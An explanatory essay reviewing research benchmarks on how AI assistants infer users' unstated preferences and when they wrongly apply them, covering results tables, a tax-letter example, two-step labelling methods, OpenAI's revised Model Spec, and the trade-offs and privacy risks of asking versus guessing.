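In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can pick up preferences that users reveal only in passing. They generated chat histories for 1,000 invented users, with more than 20,000 preferences in total. For example, a user might ask the assistant to polish an email that happens to show what they like to eat. Later the user asks a question where that preference is relevant. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers are reasonable but only one suits this user, so guessing scores 25%.

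The table shows average results for six OpenAI models.

| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against a stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same | 40.1% |
| Changes over time | 35.4% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Somebody else's, to be told apart from the user's own | 17.5% |

The 16-point gap between the first and third rows suggests that the models relied heavily on what people like the user usually want. Those preferences are a sensible starting point, but evidence from the conversation should be able to outweigh them. Suppose 90% of people with a user's background eat meat and the other 10% are vegan. The user's email asks a caterer about the vegan menu, which vegans do 20 times as often as meat-eaters. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this user is vegan rises from 10% to 69%. A model that relied only on the user's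 background would still put the chance at 10% and recommend steakhouses.

The vegan menu might be for a guest, and the models were particularly bad at telling other people's preferences from the user's own. Results varied widely around the 17.5% average. All six models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well today's best assistants would do.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, introduced RealPref, a benchmark that varies how openly users express a preference. Its 100 synthetic users may state a preference outright, mention it during a longer conversation, hint at it through metaphor or emotion, or reveal it gradually by describing their experiences over several sessions. Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered open-ended questions. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it recognised the preference,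 fitted it and was useful.

Scores fell as the hints became less direct. They also fell as unrelated conversation lengthened the history from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because the other models already made little use of preferences. In contrast, Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between histories of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their shorter histories may have been long enough to cause most of the difficulty.

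Some of these failures may come from not looking for preferences at all. With a 142,000-token history, a one-sentence reminder to review the user's past preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as worked examples or a search of the history. The models also did worse on questions that required extending a preference to a new subject than on questions about the original preference. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for environmental reasons might well want eco-friendly cleaning products.

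Multiple-choice tests may make models look better at this than they are. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong answers may all contain it, so the right one stands out. Guo and colleagues found that models generally scored lower when they judged whether a single option was suitable, even though guessing would score 50% on that test. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer without the history, which should limit this problem in their benchmark.

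Training can help. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 similar questions, and it scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Another version read the history in chunks and rewrote a short summary of the user after each one. It scored 55.2% while reading a sixteenth as much text when answering. Users can read and correct such a summary. However, the summary is written before the user asks a question, so any preference it leaves out is lost until the user reveals it again. The training and test questions also came from the same generator, so the gains might be smaller with real people.

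A newer benchmark, Jiang, Deng and colleagues' *VIBE-BENCH* (2026), requires a longer chain of inference. A model must infer a user's personality from chats about other subjects, then use it to choose how to comfort them. Fine-tuning mostly taught models superficial associations between words. The benchmark takes its correct answers from a fixed table linking personality traits to ways of handling emotions, not from users' own choices, so a model that mastered it would be applying an average finding about a personality type, which may be wrong for a particular user.

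### A letter to the tax office

Assistants also make the opposite mistake of applying a known preference when another objective should come first. For example, a user who likes jokes and bold formatting might ask for a letter to the tax office about a discrepancy in their return. The scores and weights below are invented.

| Draft | Humour | Suitability for an official | Value with weights from everyday chat (0.7, 0.3) | Value with weights for this letter (0.05, 0.95) |
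|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Plain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

The weights learned from everyday chat give the joking draft the highest score. But no official was going to read those chats, so they didn't establish how much weight suitability should get. The user had also expressed a liking for jokes in replies written to them, which doesn't imply that they want jokes in letters sent in their name.

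Dropping every personal preference would also be a mistake, because bold headings could help the official find the disputed amounts. In BenchPreS's version of this case, the right letter keeps the bold formatting and leaves out the humour.

Yoon and colleagues built 39 such tasks, including a loan application and a request to a court clerk. They combined these with ten user profiles, each containing five preferences, and human annotators marked which preferences suited each task. In about two thirds of the 1,950 combinations, the right choice was to leave the preference out. One loan application still began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Forgetting doesn't explain such errors, because every model could recall the stored preferences perfectly when asked.

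Unsuitable preferences sometimes made the letters less effective at completing the task. When the memory contained preferences, Gemini 3 Pro's average task-completion score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5. GPT-5.2 scored about 4.9 with or without them.

### Does using preferences more mean misusing them more?

Yoon and colleagues report that models that apply suitable preferences more often also apply unsuitable ones more often. They conclude that models vary in how much they personalise overall instead of selecting the preferences that fit. Their results for all ten models are less clear.

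| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| K-EXAONE | 86.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% |

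The correlation between the two columns is 0.49, but it falls to 0.07 without Mistral 7B, which rarely used either suitable or unsuitable preferences. GPT-5.2 applied suitable preferences about as often as Gemini 3 Pro but applied unsuitable ones less than half as often.

Comparisons within the same model further support the claim. Switching on step-by-step reasoning increased both suitable and unsuitable use of preferences in the two model families that the researchers tested. But an instruction to use only preferences that suited the task cut Gemini 3 Pro's misuse from 86.5% to 12.8%, while suitable use fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%, so the model can reduce misuse without reducing suitable use by the same amount. The same instruction worked less well on DeepSeek V3.2, which still misapplied 41% of unsuitable preferences.

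Such instructions can also backfire. Feng and colleagues' benchmark, RPEval, tests whether a model can tell if a stored preference should be ignored, add something to the answer or determine it. The requests are everyday ones, such as finding music or a gift. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though their prompts told them to judge whether each preference applied.

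On a separate set of failures from a commercial assistant, adding this reminder reduced the share of requests handled entirely correctly from 48% to 13%. This may differ from the BenchPreS result partly because most models have learned that official letters shouldn't contain emojis, while it is harder to tell whether a user's taste in music should affect a request for something to fall asleep to. The reminder may simply have drawn more attention to the stored preferences.

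Feng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but they tested only four models, too few to establish a trend. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1 (12% compared with 28%), which fits their suggestion, but the lowest score, 6%, came from Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model they tested.

### Deciding before answering

A model may correctly label a user's preference, such as a liking for jokes, as unsuitable for a reply and still follow it when writing that reply. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked models to label each preference "apply" or "suppress", and separately asked them to write the reply. Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS, yet its written replies averaged 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 for letting unsuitable preferences through.

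The researchers then asked the models for the labels and the reply together. Most errors now came from wrong labels that the model followed, rather than correct labels that it ignored. The effect was strongest in Ministral-3-8B, which correctly suppressed 84% of unsuitable preferences when it just had to label them, but only 19% when it also had to write a reply.

To find out why, they measured how strongly the models leaned towards each label:

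s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

A positive score means that the model favours applying the preference over suppressing it. Asking Ministral-3-8B to write a reply afterwards raised its score on BenchPreS by about 3.0 on average. A rise of that size, from −1 to 2, increases the chance of "apply" from 27% to 88%. Asking the model to print a fixed sentence instead of a reply barely changed the score, so having a second task wasn't the cause.

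In nearly every test, the models could still tell suitable from unsuitable preferences about as well as before, because the scores for both had moved in the same direction. They were like a teacher who still ranks essays correctly but now passes almost all of them. After the average shift was subtracted from each score, Ministral-3-8B suppressed 71% of unsuitable preferences in the test portion of BenchPreS, up from 15%.

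Developers can get a similar effect with two calls to the model. For the tax letter, the model would label jokes "suppress" and bold formatting "apply" in the first call, then write the letter in the second with those labels in the prompt. The table shows how much unsuitable preferences affected the replies on the same 1–10 scale, averaged over the four models that Jang and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark | Reply only | Labels and reply in one call | Labels in a separate call |
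|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| RPEval, stated preferences | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| RPEval, implied preferences | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The separate call works very well for formal letters, and on average the replies followed suitable preferences slightly better than before. But when preferences are only implied, it does no better than a single call, probably because the labels are less reliable. Even when the models only had to label preferences, they correctly suppressed just 66% to 75% of the unsuitable implied ones, compared with 79% to 99% in BenchPreS. The second call also adds cost and delay.

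Feng and colleagues try to improve the decision itself by considering why the user worded the request as they did. Their method, RP-Reasoner, uses the rule

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The model lists possible intentions, such as wanting rhythmic music or calm audio. For each one, it predicts what the user would have typed and compares that with the actual request. Someone who wanted a strong beat would probably have mentioned it, so "help me sleep" counts against that intention. The model then ranks the intentions twice, once by this comparison and once by how plausible they are given the memory, and picks the one with the lowest combined rank.

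This method handled every preference correctly in 73% of the requests that the commercial assistant had failed, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. Feng and colleagues say it resolves about 80% of the failures, but the improvement is smaller than that suggests because the plain prompt already succeeded on nearly half. On RPEval's harder questions with several preferences, the share handled correctly rose from 1% to 24%.

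### What developers tell assistants to do

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revision is organised around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

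*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully," on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. In the tax letter, the user wants to resolve a discrepancy and professional norms call for a serious tone, so both principles favor seriousness over the user's stored liking for jokes.

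Cases where considerations conflict are harder. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples because several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. BenchPreS has the same limitation by design, because Yoon and colleagues left out tasks on which reasonable people might disagree, such as writing to a former partner about shared responsibilities. A joke in that message might ease the tension or start an argument, depending on the relationship.

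A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The article compares the Spec to Anthropic's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses to guide its own models.

### Asking or guessing

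An assistant could ask users about preferences they haven't stated. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tested how well assistants uncover hidden preferences this way. GPT-4o played users who had one to three preferences and revealed them only when a question touched on them. The assistants were four small models from 2023 and 2024, and they could ask up to ten questions. They wrote a full response after each answer, and the conversation ended when a judge found that the response satisfied every preference.

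With three hidden preferences, all the assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The order of the questions mattered. When a user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini started with broad questions and asked about dietary restrictions in its third. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions of India, particular dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Assistants often learned a preference but then neglected it or followed it only partly.

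Showing the user a draft worked better than asking questions alone. In one version of the test, each question came with a draft summary of an article, and the user could either answer the question or comment on the draft. The average success rate for the two assistants compared rose from 73% to 95%, while the number of exchanges stayed at about 4.8. Seeing a draft may remind people of preferences they wouldn't have thought to mention. Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that ordinary users would stay this engaged, but many people already correct drafts they dislike.

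These tests probably understate how much questions burden users. The simulated users never got bored, and the judge ended the conversation as soon as the assistant succeeded. A real assistant has no such judge, so it must decide when to stop asking.

A rough calculation shows when an assistant should ask about an unstated preference. Suppose a user wants a letter about a tax bill, a wrong guess would mean ten minutes of rewriting, and answering a question would take half a minute. If the answer would settle the matter, asking saves time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. The assistant can be almost certain that the user doesn't want jokes in the letter, so it should leave them out without asking. But there might be a 40% chance of guessing wrongly whether the user wants to dispute the bill or pay it in instalments. Asking about that takes half a minute and saves an average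 of four minutes of rewriting.

A mistake is more serious when an assistant sends messages on its own, because the user won't see the letter before it reaches the tax office. But Yoon and colleagues point out that systems meant to work without the user can't keep checking what the user wants. A developer could have the assistant leave out personal style by default when it writes to a third party, and hold important letters for the user's approval.

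Guessing saves time, but it also carries a privacy risk. A user can decline to answer a question about which foods they avoid, but may not know when the assistant has inferred their diet from an email. The same methods could reveal their health or personality. Feng and colleagues warn that more precise use of memory could make profiling and manipulation easier. Asking carries a privacy risk too, because the assistant may store the answers.

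Some benchmarks now include such risks. The histories in PersonaMem-v2 contain phone numbers and software passwords that users shared by accident, as well as requests not to remember something. Jiang and colleagues argue that a responsible model shouldn't use such details to personalise its answers. Whether a detail is appropriate can also depend on who will read the reply. One of their model's summaries includes a user's mild pollen allergy, which would help an assistant plan a spring walk but would be inappropriate in a letter to the user's landlord.
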